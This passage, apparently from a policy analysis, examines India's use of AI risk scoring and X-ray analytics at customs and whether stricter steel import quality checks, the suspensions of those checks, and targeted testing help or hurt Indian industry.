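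More than 86 per cent of import and export consignments pass without any physical contact, a customs board member said in 2026, according to A2Z Taxcorp. For products that need certification from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), officers receive an instruction from the system to confirm it, according to a customs notice on TaxTMI. This confirms that the paperwork is in order but does not test the goods.

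Customs has also worked on a basic weakness in its data. Importers write the same supplier's name in many ways. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning-driven codification of entities and goods descriptions* (Vijayakumar and Dhamanikar, 2025), written by two Indian customs officials, explains how software groups similar names and addresses and gives each foreign supplier a single code. The software then groups and codes that supplier's product descriptions in the same way. A valuation model can compare the declared price with earlier prices for the same product from the same supplier, and an offence database links past violations to the supplier, importer and product.

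This would be a good foundation for a steel system. If BIS recorded laboratory results under the same supplier codes, one failed test could raise the risk score of later shipments from that mill, whoever imported them. The models now serve other purposes. Vijayakumar and Dhamanikar credit them with seizures of heroin, methamphetamine and cigarettes, and with finding commercial fraud. They say customs regularly measures false positives and detection rates, but do not give the figures.

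Customs also applies AI to X-ray images of containers. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes models that identify products, locate objects, estimate weight and detect contents that are less uniform than the declaration suggests. An officer looks at the image and the AI results, then decides whether the container is suspicious. The models have helped to find firecrackers and hidden cigarettes. They could find something else packed among steel bars, but strong and weak steel look alike in an X-ray because they have almost the same density. Many large coils also travel in the open hold of a ship rather than in containers.

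The next upgrade may combine these tools. The 2026 budget included a plan for an AI-enabled Customs Integrated System within two years, but according to Taxscan, the government has given no details of its AI models.

### What auditors found

Official audits have found gaps in the data that such models need. In its 2023 report, CAG identified six import declarations from October 2019 to March 2020 that had no examination report, although the Risk Management System had selected them for examination. Six is very few among millions of declarations, but a model can't learn from an inspection that has no report.

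The same audit found a larger problem with countries of origin. Customs records the origin once for the whole declaration and again for each item. In 38,930 declarations with a single item, the two entries should have been identical, but they differed in 28,758 cases and the item's origin was blank in the other 10,172. The auditor had reported similar mismatches in two earlier audits. Origin is central to spotting an unusual route, and although Customs installed a software fix in October 2022, a model trained on the older records would still learn these errors.

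In a few cases the system cleared imports that did not meet the required conditions, according to CAG (2021). A later audit, CAG's *Customs for the period ended March 2024* (2026), was meant to review all transactions electronically. Customs did not supply complete national data, so auditors used traditional methods in 47 of its 70 regional offices. They found wrong tariff codes, misapplied exemptions and other breaches involving Rs 64 crore.

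These audits do not establish how accurate the Risk Management System is. The 2023 audit did not examine the system in detail, and the 2026 auditors could not get the full data. An independent auditor should have access to the flags, the inspection results and the random checks before customs or the steel ministry relies on similar scores to hold steel shipments.

### How many flags would be right?

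When sub-standard shipments are rarer, a larger share of a model's flags will be wrong. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 shipments and a model that flags 80 per cent of the sub-standard ones and 5 per cent of the good ones.

| Share of shipments that are bad | Bad shipments flagged | Good shipments flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Bad shipments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
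| 0.5% | 40 | about 498 | about 538 | 7% | 10 |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 650 | 25% | 40 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% | 200 |

If 2 per cent of shipments are bad, 160 of the 650 flagged shipments are bad, or about a quarter. Testing 650 shipments at random would find about 13 bad ones, so testing the flagged shipments finds about 12 times as many. That is a strong argument for using the model to choose which shipments to test, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for rejecting steel, since about three out of four rejected shipments would be sound.

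Reducing false alarms would help more than catching a few more bad shipments. At the 2 per cent rate, if the model flagged only 1 per cent of good shipments, it would flag 258 shipments in total, and 62 per cent of them would be bad. If it instead caught 95 per cent of bad shipments but still flagged 5 per cent of good ones, only 28 per cent of the flagged shipments would be bad.

### The cost of a wrong flag

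A wrong flag harms an importer mainly through delay. At the FY26 average import value of about Rs 94,000 a tonne, a 500-tonne consignment is worth Rs 4.7 crore. If the importer borrows at 12 per cent a year, a ten-day wait for test results costs about Rs 1.5 lakh (150,000 rupees) in interest, before storage charges and any stoppage at the factory. Officials could avoid much of this by taking a sample and releasing the steel on a bond while the laboratory tests it, but a factory may then have used the steel before a bad result arrives.

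A steel system that added hundreds of long holds would also conflict with the government's aim of clearing cargo faster. In June 2026 the customs board called shorter waiting times for cargo its top operational priority, according to Asianet Newsable's *CBIC prioritises reducing cargo dwell times, removing trade roadblocks* (2026). The board also planned to use AI on scanned containers to speed up clearance.

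Missing a sub-standard shipment can do more harm than a false alarm, but how much depends on what the steel is used for. Weak plate in a bridge is dangerous, while slightly thin sheet in a filing cabinet is a commercial nuisance. A sensible system would accept more false alarms for steel used in structures and pressure vessels than for steel used in furniture.

### Who answers for it

Under Indian law an officer, not the software, makes the decision that binds the importer. Under the customs notice on TaxTMI, officers who think a system instruction does not fit a declaration must record their reasons and decide according to the law. An officer may seize goods under the Customs Act of 1962 only if the officer has reason to believe the goods are liable to confiscation. A high risk score alone would probably be weak support for that belief, whereas a failed laboratory test would be much stronger.

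The importer's rights become clearer as the case becomes more formal:

- If an officer changes the importer's own assessment and the importer disagrees, the officer must issue a reasoned order within 15 days.
- Before confiscating goods or imposing a penalty, customs must normally state its grounds and give the importer a chance to respond.
- The importer can appeal to the Commissioner (Appeals) within 60 days of an order, and after that to a specialised tribunal.
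- If a customs laboratory finds against the goods, the importer can ask for a retest within ten days of learning the result.

None of this helps much when a flag only delays a shipment. Importers normally cannot appeal a decision to select their goods for inspection, and customs keeps its risk criteria confidential. They can complain to senior officers or ask a High Court to intervene, but customs may well release the steel before a court hears the case. The Act also protects the government and its officers from lawsuits over actions taken in good faith. Customs regulations bar port operators from charging storage on goods that officers have detained, but importers often have to argue over who pays.

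The India AI Governance Guidelines, published by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025, call for more openness than this. Their principles include accountability, fairness and AI that people can understand, and they recommend human oversight and accessible ways to complain. The guidelines are voluntary and give importers no new right of appeal. To follow them, the steel ministry could name the agency responsible for the system, tell importers the general reason for a hold and set a deadline for releasing or testing the steel. An importer can respond to a reason such as "the heat number on this certificate appears on two other shipments", but not to "high risk score".

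### How exporters could adapt

Specific explanations also help dishonest traders learn what to avoid. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes how fraudsters change their methods after a system blocks them and keep trying until something works. A steel exporter could do the same by sending small consignments with different documents and noting which ones customs holds.

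An importer could easily hide the warning sign of a low price by declaring a higher one. At a customs duty of 7.5 per cent, overstating the price by Rs 10,000 a tonne adds Rs 750 a tonne in duty. It adds no duty if the steel qualifies for a zero rate under a trade agreement, and most of India's steel imports come from countries with such agreements. A trader could also sell through an established importer with a clean record, or split an order into consignments of up to 10 tonnes to use the simplified annual registration, which contains little information for a model to analyse.

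Honest trade also changes, as importers switch suppliers when prices move. A new check elsewhere can also change which shipments reach the model. For example, if the steel ministry's licence check stopped most steel from unlicensed mills, the remaining bad shipments would come from licensed mills and look more ordinary. Officials would have to retrain the model on recent test results, including those from random checks.

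An exporter who knows every rule in the model can forge a consistent set of documents, but cannot make a weak coil pass a properly conducted tensile test. Officials could therefore tell importers how the scoring works, as long as they keep the random selection unpredictable and have their own staff choose the coils and cut the samples.

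## Do stricter import checks help Indian industry or hurt it?

Stricter import checks help Indian companies that make steel and hurt many that buy it. The government has not measured either effect, so it is unclear which is larger. The ministry's position has shifted repeatedly. In June 2025 it extended its quality rules to the raw material used to make imported products, and by June 2026 it had suspended about two-fifths of the standards it enforces.

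### The steelmakers' case

Steelmakers base their economic argument on investment. In November T. V. Narendran of Tata Steel told reporters that an industry "investing significant capital in building capacity, should not be unfairly impacted", Business Standard reported. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated that India needs to invest $400 billion to reach 600 million tonnes of capacity by 2047, or roughly $1,050 for each tonne of annual capacity it adds.

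Suppose a new mill earns $100 a tonne after running costs and would take over ten years to recover its investment. If imports pushed the price down by $50, it would take over twenty. A company that expected this might not build the mill, and India would then need more foreign steel as demand grew. In September, the ratings agency Fitch called higher imports the key risk to Indian steelmakers' margins, according to Business Standard.

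This is an argument against cheap steel of any quality, and a quality rule addresses low prices only indirectly. The argument is also weaker when prices are high, which is why the ministry rejected the mills' request for more protection in October.

The safety argument applies more directly to quality. Tarun Kumar Khulbe, chief executive of Jindal Stainless, points out that stainless steel goes into kitchen utensils, power stations, drug factories and vehicles. He told the Hindi newspaper Jagran in October 2026 that traders buy on price and that the harm usually appears only after a long time. A household can't tell by looking whether a pan will corrode in three years. When buyers can't judge quality, careful producers struggle to charge more for it, so a compulsory standard can protect both buyers and those producers. But Khulbe's company competes with the imports, and he linked the danger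 to current shipments by citing China's reputation for low-quality goods, which is much weaker evidence than test results.

Steelmakers also want equal treatment. Indian mills must meet the compulsory standards too, and those that pay for testing and certification object to competing with mills that do not.

### The buyers' case

Certification hurts manufacturers that buy steel mainly by driving away suppliers. A foreign mill that sells only a few hundred tonnes a year to India may decide that a licence is not worth the cost and the wait, even if its steel is excellent. The remaining sellers can then charge its Indian customers more.

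Stricter checks can also hurt Indian buyers by delaying imports. If a rule takes effect after a buyer has paid, the buyer can be left without the money or the steel. Construction World's *Steel Ministry Extends QCO Exemptions To Ease Supply Gaps* reports that in 2025 importers of stainless sheet told the ministry they had already made large advance payments to foreign mills. They also said that two common families of stainless steel were in short supply because Indian capacity was still growing.

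Buyers also suspect that the rules exist to shield Indian steel producers, and the Ministry of Steel's explanation partly supports them. When the ministry suspended 55 standards in November 2025, it said it kept the rest to counter unfair trade, safeguard national security and support small steelmakers, and because Indian mills already had enough capacity. It did not list product safety, though that may have been an unstated reason, since the ministry generally describes the orders as a way to ensure good steel for users. But adequate domestic capacity suggests only that buyers can manage without imports, whatever their quality.

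Expensive steel can also defeat the purpose of protecting industry. If an Indian utensil maker pays more for steel sheet than a Chinese competitor does, shops may import finished pans instead, and the Indian steel mill loses the utensil maker's business.

### Objections from exporting countries

The Japanese embassy's 2024 complaint was about port delays, but exporting countries also have a legal argument. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, product rules must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, such as national security, preventing deceptive practices, or protecting health and safety. The agreement also requires governments to accept other countries' test results where possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance.

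India's steel rules are open to challenge on both points. BIS does not accept an accredited Japanese laboratory's report for a licence, and protecting small steel producers is not a listed objective. India could reply that it needs test results it can verify and that the list is illustrative. In the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, the United States, the European Union and other members have questioned Indian quality control orders on various products. Governments can raise concerns there without starting a formal dispute, and no WTO panel has ruled on the steel orders.

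In 2016, Japan challenged an earlier Indian safeguard duty on hot-rolled steel at the WTO, and a panel largely upheld its complaint in 2018. The duty had expired before the panel reported. India appealed, but the WTO's appeals body soon stopped functioning, so the case was never resolved. Winning at the WTO may therefore bring an exporter little practical relief.

### Eighteen months of changing rules

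The ministry tightened the rules once and has relaxed them many times since.

| Date | What the ministry did |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Required the input steel of imported products to meet Indian Standards |
| July 2025 | Exempted goods shipped by 15 July, and products under 202 licences |
| Later in 2025 | Exempted stainless flat products from the input rule until 31 December |
| 20 November 2025 | Suspended 55 of 151 standards and extended the stainless exemption to 31 March 2026 |
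| 31 March 2026 | Extended the stainless exemption to 30 September |
| 27 April 2026 | Exempted some stainless flat products from the quality order altogether, if shipped by 26 October |
| 20 June 2026 | Suspended three more standards until 31 March 2027 and two others for three years |

### The rule on input steel

The June 2025 rule extended the checks one step back in the production chain. Suppose a Vietnamese company holds a BIS licence for cold-rolled sheet and makes the sheet from hot-rolled coil bought from an unlicensed Chinese mill. Before June 2025, India checked only whether the company had a licence for the sheet. Under the new rule, the coil also had to meet its own Indian Standard, so the sheet could be barred even if it passed every test.

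The ministry mainly wanted foreign competitors to meet the same requirement as Indian companies, according to Legality Simplified's *Clarificatory Order on Steel Quality Control Order*. An Indian company making the same sheet has to use coil that meets the Indian Standard. The ministry described the change as a clarification and said it had issued no new quality control order.

The parity argument has some merit, because an Indian rolling mill that can't buy cheap uncertified coil is at a disadvantage against a foreign mill that can. But the rule adds little for the person who uses the sheet. The standard for cold-rolled sheet already covers the properties that matter in use, although testing a few samples can miss flaws that began in the coil. India could also achieve parity by letting its mills use any coil if the finished sheet meets the standard.

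The exemptions began almost immediately. A Ministry of Steel notice exempted goods shipped by 15 July, which in effect gave importers a month's notice. The 202 exempted licences cover products supplied by integrated steel plants, which make steel from raw materials and roll it themselves. These plants buy no input steel, so a separate check made little sense for them. The ministry also exempted certain tariff codes until 31 October.

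Stainless steel received the longest relief. ELP's *Alerts & Updates 27th Nov 2025* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, records the extension from December to March. PSU Watch's *Steel Ministry eases import rules for select stainless-steel flat products* reports that a further order on 31 March moved the date to the end of September in response to stainless importers. Because the ministry keeps postponing the rule shortly before it is due to take effect, importers that order steel three months ahead cannot plan around it, and steelmakers cannot rely on it when deciding whether to build a stainless mill.

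### The November 2025 suspensions

The ministry suspended 42 standards for three years and 13 for one year. The 13 cover speciality steels that the government wants Indian companies to start making, with subsidies under its production-linked incentive scheme. In the scheme's latest round, launched the same month, 56 companies have promised to invest Rs 11,887 crore and add 8.29 million tonnes of capacity, according to the Ministry of Steel.

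The one-year suspensions were due to end around 20 November 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry renewed them. If it did not, the 13 standards became enforceable again without any new order. The shortage that justified the suspensions has probably not ended, since companies that signed up for subsidies after November 2025 have had little time to build and test a production line. Buyers of these grades could again need a licensed foreign mill before any Indian mill can supply the steel.

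The suspensions pleased others besides Indian buyers. The Chinese trade publisher Mysteel called the accompanying extension of stainless steel exemptions a reprieve for China's producers (*A reprieve for China's stainless sector as India extends QCO exemptions*, 2025).

### Small firms against small firms

On 27 April 2026 the ministry went further and lifted the quality order itself for stainless flat products under four standards, so buyers could use any mill in any country. The standards cover general-purpose sheet and plate, sheet for utensils, low-nickel sheet for utensils and kitchen appliances, and semi-finished flat products. BigMint's *Steel ministry grants temporary QCO exemption for select stainless steel flat products* (2026) reports that micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) had asked for the change because they could not find certain grades in India and had trouble with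 certification.

Two months later, over 100 small stainless firms asked the ministry to bring the order back, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Stainless Steel MSMEs Flag Import Surge, Seek Quality Control Order* (2026). Their two associations represent companies that melt stainless steel in induction furnaces or re-roll it into thinner products. *Small and medium-scale Indian stainless steel producers seek reintroduction of mandatory QCO* (Das, 2026) quotes their warning that low-priced Chinese imports threatened "thousands of jobs".

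Utensil workshops and re-rolling mills are both MSMEs, but the workshops use imported sheet as a raw material, while the mills compete with it. The ministry therefore cannot decide whether to tighten import checks just by promising to help small firms. It would need to know how many people the workshops and mills each employ and how much a change in the price of sheet affects them, and neither side has published comparable figures.

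The ministry did not restore the order. It had already extended the relief before the associations' appeal became public, through the Ministry of Steel's *Steel and Steel Products (Quality Control) Amendment Order, 2026* (2026), published in the official gazette on 22 June. The amendment identifies the five standards it suspends only by serial number. The three suspended until March 2027 appear to be the main standards for stainless sheet, since the certification consultancy Aleph India's page *BIS QCO for The Steel and Steel Products* (2026) links the amendment to stainless plate, sheet and strip. If none of the five was already among the 55 suspended in November, the ministry had by then suspended 60 of its 151 standards.

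### What the stainless figures show

India imported 53,271 tonnes of stainless flat products from China in July 2026, about 2.9 times the FY26 monthly average of 18,576 tonnes, Jagran reports. Imports in June and July together were 197 per cent higher than a year earlier. In September China exported 65,000 tonnes to India, 367 per cent more than in September 2025.

The order of 27 April probably contributed to this increase. Steel loaded in May would have arrived by June or July, and some mills that previously could not sell to India now could. But the associations' own evidence suggests that stainless imports were already growing fast.

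| Imports | Period | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All stainless steel | April 2026 | +65% |
| All finished steel | April 2026 | +31% |
| Stainless flat products from China | June–July 2026 | +197% |
| All finished steel | June–July 2026 | +29% |

The associations reported the 65 per cent rise in April in their letter and blamed it on the suspension. The ministry issued its order with four days of April left, so the order can explain almost none of that month's rise. The earlier exemption from the input rule may explain some of it. Imports of all Chinese steel, including many products that the stainless order does not cover, also more than doubled between April and June.

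Other factors also encouraged stainless steel imports. The safeguard duty does not apply to stainless steel. Importers initially had to ship by 26 October to use the exemption, and BigMint reported in April that buyers might bring orders forward. They may also have hurried because DGTR is investigating alleged dumping of stainless steel from China, Indonesia and Vietnam, though the investigation had led to no duty by late October. To estimate the effect of the April order, an analyst would have to compare the exempted products month by month with similar stainless products still under certification.

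None of these figures is evidence about the steel's quality. The associations wrote that Chinese steel "not compliant with BIS standards" was entering India, but that may mean only that the mills had no licence. The day after the order, one market participant told BigMint that "second-choice" material might enter the market. That forecast may have been right, but a rise in tonnage cannot confirm it.

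Stainless steel would be unusually easy to check. The 300 series usually contains about 8 per cent nickel or more, while the cheaper 200 series replaces much of the nickel with manganese and generally resists corrosion less well. A handheld X-ray analyser can tell them apart in seconds. 200-series steel can be good for its purpose, but selling it as 300-series steel is fraud. If BIS had tested a few hundred coils before the April order and a few hundred after, India would now know whether relaxing the rule had let in more mislabelled steel.

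The suspension also makes it harder for the ministry to keep the draft policy's promise to discourage sub-standard imports, because it is not enforcing the main stainless standards until 31 March 2027. If AI flagged a shipment of stainless sheet and a laboratory confirmed that it was sub-standard, officials would have no ground to stop it under the steel quality order. The buyer could still sue if the sheet had been falsely described.

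### Prices and independent evidence

The price evidence is too limited to show what certification costs. World Trade Scanner's *Steel Ministry Suspends QCO Enforcement on 55 Indian Standards to Protect MSMEs*, a newsletter article that opposes the quality control orders, claims that domestic prices rose and good steel left the market. It says Chinese steel is at least $100 a tonne cheaper than comparable Indian steel, a difference of 15 to 20 per cent.

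Even if that gap is accurate, it does not measure the effect of the quality orders. The ordinary customs duty of 7.5 per cent and the safeguard duty of about 12 per cent would together explain a gap of that size on products subject to both. Freight, Chinese excess capacity and the cost of coking coal also affect it. The gap would be relevant to the dispute over quality orders only if it were wider for products that need a licence than for similar products that do not.

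Small manufacturers have been more specific about duties. When the government was considering raising the safeguard duty from 12 to 24 per cent in 2025, they warned that steel could cost Rs 4 to Rs 5 more per kilogram, according to SSMB. A workshop using 200 tonnes a year would pay an extra Rs 8 lakh to Rs 10 lakh. In October 2026, small firms in the industrial city of Coimbatore asked for relief from steel duty as their raw material costs rose, Business Standard reported. Buyers can calculate the cost of a duty from its published rate, but the cost of a licence rule is harder to see because it comes from suppliers that never apply and orders that arrive late.

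In 2025 a committee led by Rajiv Gauba, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, recommended withdrawing, suspending or deferring more than 200 quality control orders across many industries, largely because they made inputs scarcer and more expensive. The steel ministry's suspensions followed the same reasoning. But the recommendation was based on industry complaints rather than measurements, and the ministry acknowledged in April 2025 that it had not assessed how the steel orders affected production or consumption.

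Economists could now use the suspensions to assess the effect of stricter checks, by comparing prices, imports and test failures for products under the suspended standards with those for products under the standards still in force, before and after November 2025. The ministry chose many of the suspended standards because Indian supply was short, so economists would have to allow for the possibility that prices for those products were already moving differently.

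### The Transition Facilitation order

In June 2026 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, issued the Transition Facilitation (Quality Control) Order, a compromise between full certification and none. Indian manufacturers with permission under the order can buy from suppliers licensed under BIS's Scheme II instead of the Scheme I licence otherwise required, according to Prokerala's *DPIIT notifies quality control order to bolster supply chains, facilitate industry compliance* (2026).

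Scheme I is the factory-inspection system that foreign steel mills go through. Under Scheme II, which India has mainly used for electronics, a manufacturer has its product tested at a BIS-recognised laboratory and declares that its production meets the standard. BIS does not normally inspect the factory first. This saves time, but BIS learns less about whether the factory can make every batch as well as the sample.

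DPIIT calls the new route risk-based. *Govt Introduces Alternative Import Compliance System Instead of QCOs* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that officials will consider a company's technical capability, compliance record, and commitment to new technology, design, research and domestic supply chains. A company's compliance record is relevant to the risk of bad products, but commitment to research is an industrial policy goal that a small workshop may find hard to demonstrate. The industry fears that the new route will add another layer of scrutiny.

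The order probably does not cover steel. In its statement, DPIIT refers to its own quality control orders and does not mention steel, whose orders come from the Ministry of Steel. A Scheme II licence may therefore not be enough for a buyer of imported sheet. The steel ministry could adopt a similar route. For low-risk products, this would address shortages better than suspending a standard altogether, because somebody would still test the steel.

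### Reactions to the draft policy

Few of the published reactions to the draft address the AI proposal. The most detailed public submission came from the Odisha Steel Producers Association, whose state expects to hold nearly a third of India's steel capacity by 2047. Its recommendations to Poundrik, the steel secretary, concentrate on land, iron ore and government charges, according to Business Standard's *Steel producers seek land, iron ore reforms in National Steel Policy 2047* (2026). For example, the association wants a cap on the administrative charges, now 7 per cent, that Odisha adds to land compensation, and easier rules for replacing felled forest.

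These priorities are understandable. A company planning a steel plant knows what land will cost and can ask for a specific change to the law. The ministry has not said who would run the AI monitoring or what would happen after an alert, so companies have little to support or oppose.

Comment on imports has also focused on older questions. Narendran's November remarks were about protection from Chinese steel, and the Business Standard editorial did not mention the monitoring. This does not mean that importers accept it, and they may object strongly once they learn whether an alert can delay their goods.

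The ministry's open house on 28 October was an opportunity to raise the subject, but the ministry had not organised it as a consultation on the draft. According to Prokerala, the agenda covered SIMS, its simplified version SARAL SIMS, and exemptions from quality control orders. This suggests that importers' most pressing concern was dealing with the existing rules. Each organisation could send one representative, and outside consultants could not speak for a company. The Shipping Tribune's *Ministry of Steel to hold Open House on Steel Import Issues* shows that the ministry had announced at least one similar meeting before it published the draft. The ministry does not appear to have published an account of what participants said in October.

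### Could targeted checks replace certification?

Targeted testing could replace factory certification for many ordinary steel products, if the standards stayed compulsory and importers faced large enough losses for violating them. Any mill could then sell to India without a prior licence. The importer would supply test results from an accredited laboratory, and officials would test some arriving shipments, chosen partly by risk score and partly at random.

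Whether this would deter a dishonest importer depends on the chance of being caught. If the importer gains G by passing off bad steel as good and loses L when caught, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds

p = G / (G + L)

Suppose good steel sells for Rs 94,000 a tonne and an importer buys bad steel for Rs 84,000. Selling it as good steel gains the importer Rs 10,000 a tonne. If officials order the steel scrapped, the importer loses the Rs 84,000, ignoring its scrap value. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 10,000 / 94,000, or about 11 per cent. A fine of another Rs 94,000 a tonne would lower that threshold to about 5 per cent.

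This is a manageable amount of testing. If India's FY26 imports had arrived in 500-tonne consignments, there would have been about 13,000, and 11 per cent of them would have been about 1,400. At ten samples each, laboratories would have had to test about 14,000 samples, while BIS laboratories have handled more than 100,000 samples of all products in a year. A risk model that was better than chance at finding bad steel could deter it equally well with fewer tests. More tests would be needed if only some coils in a consignment were bad, since inspectors could miss them.

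Deterrence works poorly against an importer with nothing to lose, such as a company set up for a single shipment that closes when customs finds the fraud. Certification partly avoids this problem, because BIS can cancel the foreign mill's licence and the mill has a representative in India who answers for it. Under targeted testing, officials could hold a deposit from a new importer until its first few shipments pass.

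Targeted testing may not be enough for steel whose failure could kill someone. Even a small share of undetected bad steel may be too much, and a penalty after a gas cylinder bursts comes too late to prevent the accident. It would be sensible to keep factory certification for gas cylinders, pressure vessels and structural steel, and to use targeted testing for products such as furniture sheet.

Small buyers might not gain as much as they hope. A risk model tends to rate an unfamiliar importer as high-risk, so a workshop importing its first container could face more tests than a car company with a long record. A deposit would also tie up money that a small firm needs for wages and materials. The ministry could reduce this burden by paying for tests that the steel passes and setting a short deadline for results.

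Steelmakers would gain less still, because their main complaint is about price. Cheap Chinese coil that met the Indian Standard would pass every test and enter India more easily than it does under certification. Tata Steel and the stainless re-rollers would then have to seek protection from DGTR, with evidence of dumping or injury, and buyers could see the cost of any protection in a published duty rate.
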